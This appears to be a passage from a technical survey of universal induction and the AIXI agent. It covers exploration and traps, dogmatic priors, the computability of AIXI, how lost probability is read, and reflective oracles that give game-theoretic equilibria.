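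The choice of universal machine still matters somewhat. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend agreeing on a simple machine and storing any preferred programming languages in q, where short codes can call them up. But information helps only if a short code can locate it. They cite Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book would generally be as long as the book. Two forecasters with the same data arranged differently may therefore have different vantage points.

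Storing past data in q also differs from predicting after observing it. After a long run of 0s, M's probability for a 1 is close to 0. If the run is instead stored in q and a new sequence begins, M^q's probability for a 1 stays above a fixed positive number however long the run is, because a short program can print a 1 without reading q. Restarting also gives a separate regret bound for each new sequence. This multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of sequences, so a predictor that never restarts has the better guarantee for the whole series.

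Some rivals revise their predictions as they compute for longer. One of them could approximate M well enough to reproduce the adversary's sequence, and so gain n bits on its first n terms. But if its user stops it after a set time, it becomes an ordinary program with the stopping time written into its code. To gain about k bits from its running time alone, it must run for longer than any halting program of k bits. This time grows faster than any computable function of k. The longest-running halting Turing machine with five states takes 47,176,870 steps, and for six states the number of steps is too large to write out in decimal.

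### Whether a forecaster can create information

If a rival can beat M^q only by holding information about the data, one may ask whether a clever or lucky programmer could produce that information. Levin showed in 1984 that algorithms and chance cannot reliably create information of a similar kind. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version for their own measure. Suppose a program r of length |r|, with access to q and to fair coin tosses, writes the rival's code p. Then for every x,

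$$\log_2\mathbf{E}\big[2^{\,I_q(p:x)}\big]\;\le\;|r|+c,$$

where E is the average over the coin tosses. By Markov's inequality, the probability that p holds more than |r| + c + k bits about x is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

This is because M^q already includes, as one of its hypotheses, the whole procedure of tossing coins, using r to write p, and predicting with p. This hypothesis has weight at least 2^(−|r|), up to a constant factor, so if r often produced useful code, M^q would already predict nearly as well. A programmer can still be lucky. If she writes down 20 random bits as her forecast of 20 later coin tosses, she has about one chance in a million of holding 20 bits of information about them.

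The theorem assumes that x is fixed before the programmer tosses her coins. If the same tosses later determine the data, her code can contain a great deal of information about x. New observations, such as those from a new telescope, may also give her information that is not in q, even if every physical process is computable. The comparison with M^q is therefore fair only if q includes everything her method uses.

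Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic method can do much better than M^q, assuming a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. Under this assumption, a program, possibly with random input, could carry out whatever process leads a programmer to write a predictor. Like the optimality defence, this argument restricts the forecaster's methods but not the source of the data.

The argument also has the same gap as that defence, because forecasters might be able to consult physical processes that no program can imitate. A programmer with a halting box could write code containing information that no short program could have produced from q except by great luck. The inequalities would still hold, but they would no longer imply that she cannot do much better than M^q. Adding the box's answers to q would restore the conclusion, but M^q would then have those answers too.

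No finite test could prove that a box is uncomputable, because for any finite list of questions, some program gives the same answers. For the first million questions, that program needs only about 30 bits in addition to fixed instructions. But it would have to run until the last of the halting programs stopped, which could take far longer than the age of the universe. So if a box answered new questions promptly, and people could confirm its answers in enough difficult cases, it would be strong evidence against the premise. Nobody has found such a box, and the familiar theories of physics give no reason to expect one.

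## Learning while acting: traps, exploration and the choice of prior

The forecasters discussed so far received the same data whatever they predicted, so a bad forecast only increased their log loss. An agent's actions influence which data it will see, so a bad action can deprive it of evidence and sometimes of all further reward.

### Environments and AIXI

At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all of these so far. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each history. An *environment* gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. An environment is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that most if not all problems in artificial intelligence fit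 this description.

A *discount function* gives the reward at step k a weight γₖ, and the weights have a finite sum. Let Γₜ be the total weight from step t onwards. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h\Big],$$

where rₖ is the reward at step k. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If each reward counts 99% as much as the one before, the next 459 steps contain 99% of the remaining weight. A stretch that contains nearly all the remaining weight is the agent's *effective horizon*.

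Hutter's agent AIXI does not know its environment. It uses the mixture

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and follows a policy with the highest value in ξ. The mixture is a version of M that takes the agent's actions as an extra input. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action only if, by its own prior, the expected benefit of what it might learn outweighs the cost.

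### What an agent learns from its own history

A policy π and an environment μ together give each history a probability μ^π, the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's for the observations and rewards. If μ is computable, AIXI's mixture gives every history at least 2^(−K(μ)) times this probability. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the mixture's probabilities for the whole future then merge with the true ones. Leike concludes that, with μ^π-probability 1,

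$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\;\to\;0$$

as the history grows. The agent learns what its own policy is worth, whichever policy it follows.

A universal induction agent need not learn the value of any policy other than the one it follows. Suppose an agent always pulls the left of two levers, which gives a reward of 0.5 each time, while the right one would give 1. Its forecasts for the left lever become accurate. Its estimate for the right lever changes only to the extent that its hypotheses connect the two, and it may go on expecting 0.2 there forever because nothing it sees will contradict that estimate.

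Martin-Löf randomness also depends on the policy. If π and μ are both computable, then μ^π is a computable measure and the earlier definition applies to histories directly. Suppose the left lever now pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, and a history contains only left pulls, with typical payoffs. This history is random for an agent that always pulls left, but not for one that chooses levers by tossing a fair coin, because always pulling left is a pattern that a fair coin would almost never produce. To test only the environment, one can take the actions as given and look for patterns in the payoffs. AIXI's policy is not computable, so a test of its whole histories would need access to the policy.

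Assuming that a history is Martin-Löf random does not rule out errors about actions the agent never tries. If two environments differ only after a right pull and the agent always pulls left, both give the same measure over histories, so exactly the same histories are random for both. Convergence can also fail on a random history. When an environment ignores the agent's actions, the task is pure prediction, so the failures of universal mixtures on some random sequences apply here as well.

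### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors and can open only one. In the first environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Both environments are computable, and nothing the agent sees before choosing distinguishes them.

An agent that opens the left door with probability p has an expected total reward of pm over m steps in the first environment and (1 − p)m in the second. The best policy for each environment collects m, so the agent's *regret*, measured here in lost reward instead of log loss, is (1 − p)m in the first and pm in the second. These add up to m, so in at least one environment the agent loses, in expectation, at least half of the available reward, however large m is.

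A predictor in the same position that gave each environment probability one half would incur only one bit of log loss, on the first reward, and then predict perfectly. The agent behind the wrong door also predicts perfectly after the first reward, but it can no longer use what it has learned.

No prior removes this problem. A prior that favours the first environment makes the agent choose well there and badly in the second. An agent that considers all computable environments must consider many in which an early action has irreversible consequences that no earlier observation reveals.

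### How much exploration optimality requires

No agent can act well in every environment from the start, so theorists ask whether one can learn to. An agent's *shortfall* after a history is the highest value any policy could achieve from there, minus the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* over a class of environments if its shortfall tends to 0 in every environment of the class. This definition has three versions, which differ in the kind of convergence they require.

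| Version | Requirement | Result over all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | the shortfall tends to 0 with probability 1 | no deterministic policy achieves it |
| In mean | the expected shortfall tends to 0 | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Weak | the shortfall averaged over all steps so far tends to 0 with probability 1 | BayesExp achieves it if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time |

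An example similar to one of Leike's illustrates the difficulty. An agent can pull a lever that always gives a reward of 0.5, or walk down a corridor that takes 29 steps, gives no reward and leads back to the lever. In some environments, from a certain time onwards, the corridor instead leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 forever. With the 99% discount, the walk takes up about a quarter of the remaining weight. The agent therefore loses about one eighth in value by walking for nothing, and about one quarter by ignoring an open room.

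An agent can discover the room only by walking the whole corridor, and a room that was closed on one visit may open later. A deterministic agent that stops checking does worse than the optimal policy in every environment where the room opens after its last visit, while one that never stops does worse infinitely often in the environment where the room stays closed. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over the computable environments. Their theorem does not cover randomised policies.

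AIXI eventually stops exploring. Laurent Orseau proved this with a longer corridor, so long that entering it at step t leaves only a share 1/t of the remaining value. Suppose the corridor leads nowhere, but AIXI never stops entering it. Each time it enters, its policy is worth at most 1/t, and because AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate of that value at those steps must also approach 0. But the true environment is deterministic, so its weight in the mixture never falls below its initial weight w, and AIXI could expect at least w/2 from pulling the lever instead. Since AIXI chooses what it expects to be best, it can't keep entering the corridor forever.

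Another environment is identical up to that point but afterwards gives a reward of 1 per step to any agent that enters the corridor. There, AIXI keeps pulling the lever and forever receives one half less reward per step than it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It occurs with every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments.

*BayesExp*, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds exploration to AIXI. Before each decision, it calculates how much information about the environment it could expect to gain within the effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, it spends one effective horizon maximising information gain. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. It looks for information that separates hypotheses, because an agent that sought surprising observations could watch coin tosses forever.

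In *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing among medical treatments, the agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights. In Leike's version, it follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. If the environment predicted more reward than the agent receives, it loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward loses weight when the agent draws a better one and earns more than the first predicted. Leike proved that the expected shortfall tends to 0 in every environment on the agent's list, whatever the discount function.

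Both methods can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that always uses the first lever gets a total of 1 less than the maximum. Thompson sampling, if it draws again after each pull, tries about 50 worthless levers on average before it finds the best one. This loss doesn't affect asymptotic optimality, which depends only on behavior in the limit.

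Asymptotic optimality also doesn't penalize disasters. Once the agent has gone through the wrong door, every policy is worth 0, so its shortfall is 0 and it counts as optimal from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate possible traps, because each one leads to a large reward in some computable environment. Leike credits Toby Ord with the summary that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI's reluctance to explore may be sensible in a world with many traps, but whether AIXI judges the danger correctly depends on its prior.

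### The dogmatic prior

In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed how badly that judgement can go wrong. Choose any computable deterministic policy π as a dogma. For every environment ν, define a twin that behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after its first departure from π. Let ρ be the mixture of all the twins, with the same weights as ξ, and for a small number ε let

$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho .$$

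This *dogmatic prior* still gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class. While the agent obeys π, an environment and its twin assign the same probability to the data, so no evidence reduces the twins' share. If the agent disobeys, the twins give a reward of 0, and the rest of the mixture contributes at most ε to its expected reward. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

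Suppose ε is 0.01 and the dogma is to pull the left lever, which gives a reward of 0.3, while the right one would give 1. AIXI comes to expect 0.3 from the left lever and never more than 0.01 from disobeying. If its expectations stay above 0.01 while it is still learning, it never pulls the right lever, because it believes that doing so would lose it everything, and it could correct that belief only by disobeying.

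ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. It gives every history at least 1% of the probability that ξ gives, so its log loss is at most 6.7 bits higher. But a prior that predicts well can still make an agent act badly, and Leike concludes that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

If AIXI cares only about the next reward, threats of future punishment can't influence it, and it succeeds at predicting sequences. With a longer horizon, it can fail even at prediction. In Leike's example, the prior is built to make AIXI follow a policy that predicts every third bit correctly and all others incorrectly. AIXI then gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get about half right.

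### Optimality relative to a prior

Before these results, researchers had made stronger claims for AIXI. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wrote that Hutter had proved that AIXI converges to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can do so. He added that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg called these the strongest known results for a completely general agent.

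The convergence theorem requires that some sequence of policies approach the best possible value in every environment on the list, on the histories considered. Leike explains that these histories may come from another policy that explores thoroughly. AIXI could then learn to act well from that other policy's exploration, but the theorem does not imply that AIXI will explore enough by itself.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments, so Pareto optimality cannot separate good policies from bad ones. Even an agent that always does nothing is Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose that another policy did at least as well as a deterministic policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to choose different actions after some history. Consider the environment that reproduces this history,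 then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if π is not, because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. But π does better than the other policy there, which contradicts the supposition.

AIXI also maximises the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's value over all environments, weighted by a prior, because the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. Leike shows that if the two priors differ, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. He also shows that each computable policy scores close to the maximum under some prior. He concludes that AIXI provides a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of prior.

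### Recovery and better priors

One response to traps is to consider only environments without them. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if, as time passes, an agent that switches to the best policy after acting badly can expect nearly the same value as one that followed the best policy from the start. The two-door environments are not recoverable. A finite maze in which the agent can always walk back to any place is recoverable if the effective horizon keeps growing, because the walk then takes up a shrinking share of it. With the 99% discount, the horizon stays at 459 steps, so the walk may always take up the same share.

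An agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has a regret per step that tends to 0 if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling has a guarantee on total reward that no agent can have in environments with traps.

AIXI can fail to learn even if its real environment is a harmless maze, because its hypotheses include worlds with traps, and a dogmatic prior can keep it walking in one small circle. Hutter proved that Bayesian agents with a growing horizon are strongly asymptotically optimal when their hypotheses are all finite environments in which the next observation depends only on the last observation and action, and every policy keeps returning to every state. This result requires the agents to give zero weight to nearly all the computable environments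 that AIXI was meant to handle.

The other response is to choose the universal machine carefully, since nobody would adopt a dogmatic prior on purpose. Leike suggests using his examples to identify unnatural machines. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Translating from the dogmatic machine to the original takes only 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the program's length depends mainly on the dogma, so the requirement excludes complicated dogmas but may allow simple ones such as "always pull left". It also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice in 2010 by looking for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

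A carefully chosen prior may prevent gross failures, but it cannot make AIXI asymptotically optimal, because Orseau's argument applies to every such prior.

### How computable AIXI is

An agent that knows its computable environment can calculate the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead. It may still be unable to identify the best action, because if two actions have equal value, no finite-precision calculation can prove that they are equal. Leike and Hutter show that the agent's optimal policy is limit computable, and that a policy within ε of optimal is computable.

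AIXI must also approximate the mixture, which adds a further level of difficulty. A program can approach the value of each action in the limit, but again it cannot determine whether two values are exactly equal. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not limit computable, but that for any fixed ε > 0, a version within ε of optimal is. This version may take either of two actions whose values differ by less than ε, so it doesn't need to detect exact ties.

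Leike and Hutter's lower bounds differ in strength. They show that the exact policy is not limit computable for an agent that optimises for one suitably chosen environment, which can itself only be approximated from below. In their summary of results, the bound for AIXI is only that the policy is not computable for a particular universal machine. BayesExp has a similar problem with ties, but they describe a modified version that is both limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal.

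Hutter also proposed a computable relative of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*. It searches for short programs that provably do not overestimate their own value, then follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike constructed a universal machine on which the proof system, if consistent, cannot prove this of any program. Leike considers the method needlessly complicated, since stopping an approximation of near-optimal AIXI after a fixed time also gives a computable agent.

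### Lost probability as death or as ignorance

The environments in AIXI's mixture are semimeasures, so the probabilities of the next observation may sum to less than one, because a program can stop producing observations. A predictor can rescale the remaining probabilities, but an agent that maximises expected reward must also assign a value to the missing probability.

When a semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016 that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. A dead agent keeps the rewards it has received and gets no more, as if it had entered a state where every reward is 0. An agent whose rewards are all negative would then prefer to die.

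Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to read semimeasure loss as ignorance. A hypothesis that stops predicting can be treated as an *incomplete model*, which constrains some features of the future and leaves the rest open, rather than as a prediction that the world ends. They represent it by the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Together, these measures cover every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations.

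To choose an action, the agent still needs a single number. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, a generalisation of expected value, which in this setting equals the lowest expected value over the whole set:

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p}\int u\,dp .$$

Here u is the utility of an infinite history, and p ranges over the measures in the set. The agent thus assumes the worst about whatever its hypothesis does not specify.

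Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, half of the remaining probability disappears before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 earns a reward of 2 at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so under the death reading it is worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\tfrac23 .$$

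Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, because the environment has no lower reward. Action 2 then has a value of 4/3, and the agent prefers it. The next table also shows the effect of subtracting 3 from every reward.

| Reading of the lost probability | Rewards 1 and 2: value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Rewards −2 and −1: value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
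|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the preference under the death reading, because the value of being dead stays at 0 while the other values fall. Under the ignorance reading, all values fall by 3, so the preference stays the same. The two readings agree when no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then has value 0, the same as death. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the standard definition of AIXI's value fits either reading if 0 is a possible reward.

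Wyeth and Hutter also replace rewards with more general utility functions on whole histories. They require these functions to be continuous, roughly meaning that events in the distant future matter little, because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t gives an undiscounted utility of 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never presses the button gets zero utility.

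A program can approximate the Choquet value from below if the utility is continuous, never negative, and can itbe approximated from below by a program. Under the death reading, such an approximation may not exist when rewards are negative. This advantage of the Choquet value is limited, because near-optimal AIXI is limit computable without it.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better than either interpretation.

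## Environments that contain the agent or its equals

An agent that can learn every computable environment cannot be part of one. Suppose a computable environment contained such an agent and displayed its forecasts on a screen. A program that simulated the environment would also compute the forecasts, so the agent would be a computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, it would fail on some computable sequence. An environment that contains a second universal agent is therefore not one that the first agent is guaranteed to learn.

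The same conflict arises in *matching pennies*, where two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. If a program can calculate the first player's probabilities, the second player can run it and show the side that the first is less likely to choose. The first player then wins at most about half the rounds, although anyone who knew the second player's program could win them all.

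More computing power does not solve the problem. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that if both players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither program finishes. A player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but generally cannot predict another player who has the same oracle. Kusum notes that the same problem arises for every oracle with fixed answers, because M's counterpart for that oracle makes predictions that no program using the oracle can calculate.

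### The grain-of-truth problem

Players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if each one's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game approach an equilibrium if each gives positive weight, a *grain of truth*, to the strategies that the others actually use.

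The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that lets each player choose a best strategy while giving some prior weight to the strategies her opponents actually play. If a player spreads her weight over the whole class, one of her best strategies must also be in the class. Otherwise her opponents, who spread their weight over the same class, would give no weight to the strategy she plays.

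*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any weighting of its members. In each round of this game, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set time or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose a player believes her opponent's strategy is in this class. Once either of them has defected, she expects her opponent to defect forever, so she should defect too. Until then, she only has to decide when to start defecting, and the class contains a strategy for each choice.

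If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the class no longer contains the best strategy against itself. The class of all strategies contains every best strategy, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members positive weight.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the endless simulation with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Each question specifies a program T, an input string x and a rational number p, and asks roughly whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. T may toss coins, consult the oracle or run forever. Let λ(1 | x) and λ(0 | x) be the probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0. The oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q with

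$$\lambda(1\mid x)\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-\lambda(0\mid x)$$

such that the oracle always answers "yes" when p < q and always "no" when p > q. When p = q, it may answer at random, with any probability and independently each time. If T is certain to output a bit, the two limits coincide and q is the probability that T outputs 1.

For example, let program L query the oracle on whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let q be the probability that L outputs 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes" and L would always output 0, making q equal to 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no" and L would always output 1, making q equal to 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, which requires the oracle to answer "yes" with probability exactly 1/2.

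In matching pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. Each player's program queries the oracle on whether heads has the higher expected payoff, then shows heads after a "yes" and tails after a "no". To put this query in the required form, Fallenstein and colleagues use a helper program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + D)/2, where D is the payoff from heads minus the payoff from tails. With a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the first player's helper outputs 1 with probability b, and the second player's with probability 1 − a. Both queries use p = 1/2.

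| Assumed value of b | First player's response | Second player's response | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | always heads | always tails, so b = 0 | no |
| below 1/2 | always tails | always heads, so b = 1 | no |
| exactly 1/2 | any mixture | heads half the time, only if a = 1/2 | yes, with a = 1/2 |

The oracle must therefore randomise for both players, with probability 1/2 each. Each player's program halts after a single query to the oracle.

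Fallenstein and colleagues proved that in every game with finitely many players and actions, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle. An opponent here is part of the environment program, whereas game theory usually lists the players separately from the rest of the world.

Proving that a reflective oracle exists means showing that some set of answers satisfies its definition even when the machines' outputs depend on those answers. If the oracle answers L's question "yes" with probability r, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. The definition then requires "yes" if r < 1/2 and "no" if r > 1/2, so only r = 1/2 satisfies it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of answers satisfies the definition for all questions at once.

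No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a variant of L could calculate, to within 1/3 and without querying the oracle, the probability that the oracle answers "yes" about that variant. The variant would output 0 if the estimate exceeded 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Because this output would be certain, the oracle's answer would have to be certain too. Its probability of answering "yes" would then be either 0 or 1, and the estimate would be accurate enough to show which. The variant would therefore do the opposite of what the oracle says it does, which contradicts the requirement that the oracle answer correctly.

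Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm builds tables of answers to the first k questions, to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. It can check in finite time whether a table conflicts with what the programs in those questions do in their first k steps. It extends tables that pass and backtracks when no extension passes. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so every answer eventually settles, but nobody can calculate when.

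### A class that contains its own predictor

The number q also turns a semimeasure into a probability measure. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's q must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, which divides the missing 0.2 between the two bits. Anyone with the oracle can find q to within one millionth by binary search, using 20 queries. The search never runs the program, so it works whether or not the program halts.

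Using q and 1 − q as the probabilities of the next bit turns every program's semimeasure into a measure. A program can list all programs that use the oracle, so it can list all these measures. Without an oracle, no program can list all computable measures.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show how to construct a predictor that dominates the whole class and belongs to it. M also belongs to the class that it mixes, but its predictions are only limit computable, because each is a ratio whose denominator a program can approach only from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by replacing the denominator. Let each completed measure ν have weight w_ν, and let Q be a program that outputs the bit b after x with probability

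$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(xb)}{\xi_O(x)},$$

where ξ_O is the completed measure of Q itself. Q contains a copy of its own text and finds ξ_O(x) by asking the oracle about that text, without running itself. Completion can only increase a bit's probability, so ξ_O gives b at least this probability after x. Multiplying by ξ_O(x) gives

$$\xi_O(xb)\;\ge\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(xb).$$

So ξ_O dominates every measure in the class. Solomonoff's proof then applies to every source in the class, including sources that use ξ_O's forecasts.

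Putnam's adversary is now one of these sources. It asks the oracle whether ξ_O gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, and outputs the opposite bit. If its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ξ_O's total expected squared error is at most about 34.7. Whenever ξ_O's forecast differs from 1/2, the adversary's bit is certain and ξ_O's squared error exceeds 1/4, so this happens fewer than 139 times on average. After that, ξ_O always forecasts exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers the adversary's question at random. To keep defeating ξ_O, the adversary would have to detect exact ties and break them by a fixed rule, which no program with the oracle can always do.

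### Equilibrium play

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions by asking which has the higher value, and if they are tied, either answer is acceptable. Leike and colleagues use this to prove that every environment in the class, including a Bayesian agent's mixture environment, has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can follow. A computable game in which the other players are such agents is therefore also in the class, so each agent's prior contains a grain of truth.

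A grain of truth does not ensure good play if the agents do not know the game. In Leike and colleagues' example, two agents play matching pennies repeatedly. The first plays heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third, although either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Dogmatic priors can keep both players repeating these moves, because each believes that deviating would lead to a reward of 0 forever.

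Thompson sampling avoids this trap. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use it, then for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in every computable game, even if the players do not know its rules or that other players exist. With a limit computable oracle, the players' policies are limit computable too.

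Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that the paper had not correctly stated and proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In that problem, Bayesian players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, but do not know each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if such players use ξ_O's counterpart for strategies as their belief about each opponent, they come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, if these players care almost only about the current round, each ends up showing heads about half the time.

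| What the players know | How they choose | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's programs | Best response | An exact equilibrium |
| The game, but not the others' strategies | Bayesian best response | Approximate equilibrium play from some time on, with probability 1 |
| Neither | Bayesian best response | None for every prior |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | The probability of near-best responses approaches 1 |

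Players who do not know the game need not respond well in situations that never arise, because they get no evidence about them.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could work. John Nachbar proved that certain requirements conflict, including, roughly, that every random strategy in the class must have a deterministic version in the class. The reflective class does not meet this requirement. At step t, one of its strategies shows the side that program number t is less likely to show, so every deterministic program in the class differs from this strategy at some step.

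Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another negative result by adding a small random real number to each payoff. In matching pennies, the two actions then have exactly equal value with probability 0, so rational players stop randomising. They fail either to predict each other or to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly equal value. Their guarantee therefore depends on computable payoffs and on the oracle's ability to create these ties.

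### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in these results learn about other agents but treat their own policy as separate from the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a *universe* that describes both the agent's behaviour and its environment, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. This widens the hypothesis class from computable environments to all computable universes, and the paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the class also contains universes with several such agents.

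An agent's own action can be evidence about what others in its universe will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring short programs always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment. To see why, suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the agent. A universe with two copies of the agent needs only a few more bits, to specify that the program is used twice. A universe with the agent and a particular unrelated 1,000-bit opponent needs about 2,000 bits, so its weight is about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. There may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such opponents, but their combined weight is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is within a small constant factor of the two-copy universe's weight. The prior therefore gives an exact copy a substantial share of the weight, however long the agent's program is.

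This can change what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks that, whichever choice it makes, the other player will make the same one with probability c, it expects 2c from cooperating and c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c from defecting. It therefore prefers to cooperate when c exceeds 3/4.

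This calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by the outcome an agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow *causal decision theory*, which counts only what the action causes, so they defect in a single prisoner's dilemma even against an exact copy. Critics of evidential reasoning object that one player's choice does not influence a copy that chooses independently. Better prediction alone does not resolve this dispute, because both theories can use the same forecast of what the copy will do.

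Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs about a universe that includes the agent. This equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation, and the agents' beliefs may be wrong about actions they never take.

### Rules that leave part of the data open

A reflective predictor also learns partial rules that M can fail to learn. For the rule that each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, Kusum compares ξ_O with a second predictor that uses ξ_O's forecasts for the odd bits and assigns probability 1 to the copied value on each even bit. Both predictors have the same loss on the odd bits, and the second has none on the even bits, so ξ_O's regret against it equals ξ_O's loss on the even bits.

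A program with the oracle can calculate ξ_O's forecasts, so the rival that uses them is in ξ_O's class and the regret is bounded. If the bound is 100 bits, ξ_O gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, however the odd bits are generated. The same proof does not work for M, because a rival that used M's predictions would generally not be in M's class.

Kusum generalises this to rules that only limit the probability of the next bit. Let l and u be computable functions that give a lower and an upper bound after each string. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ_O's forecast for bit t to the interval between these bounds, which is 0 if the forecast lies inside it. If the source's probabilities always respect the bounds, then

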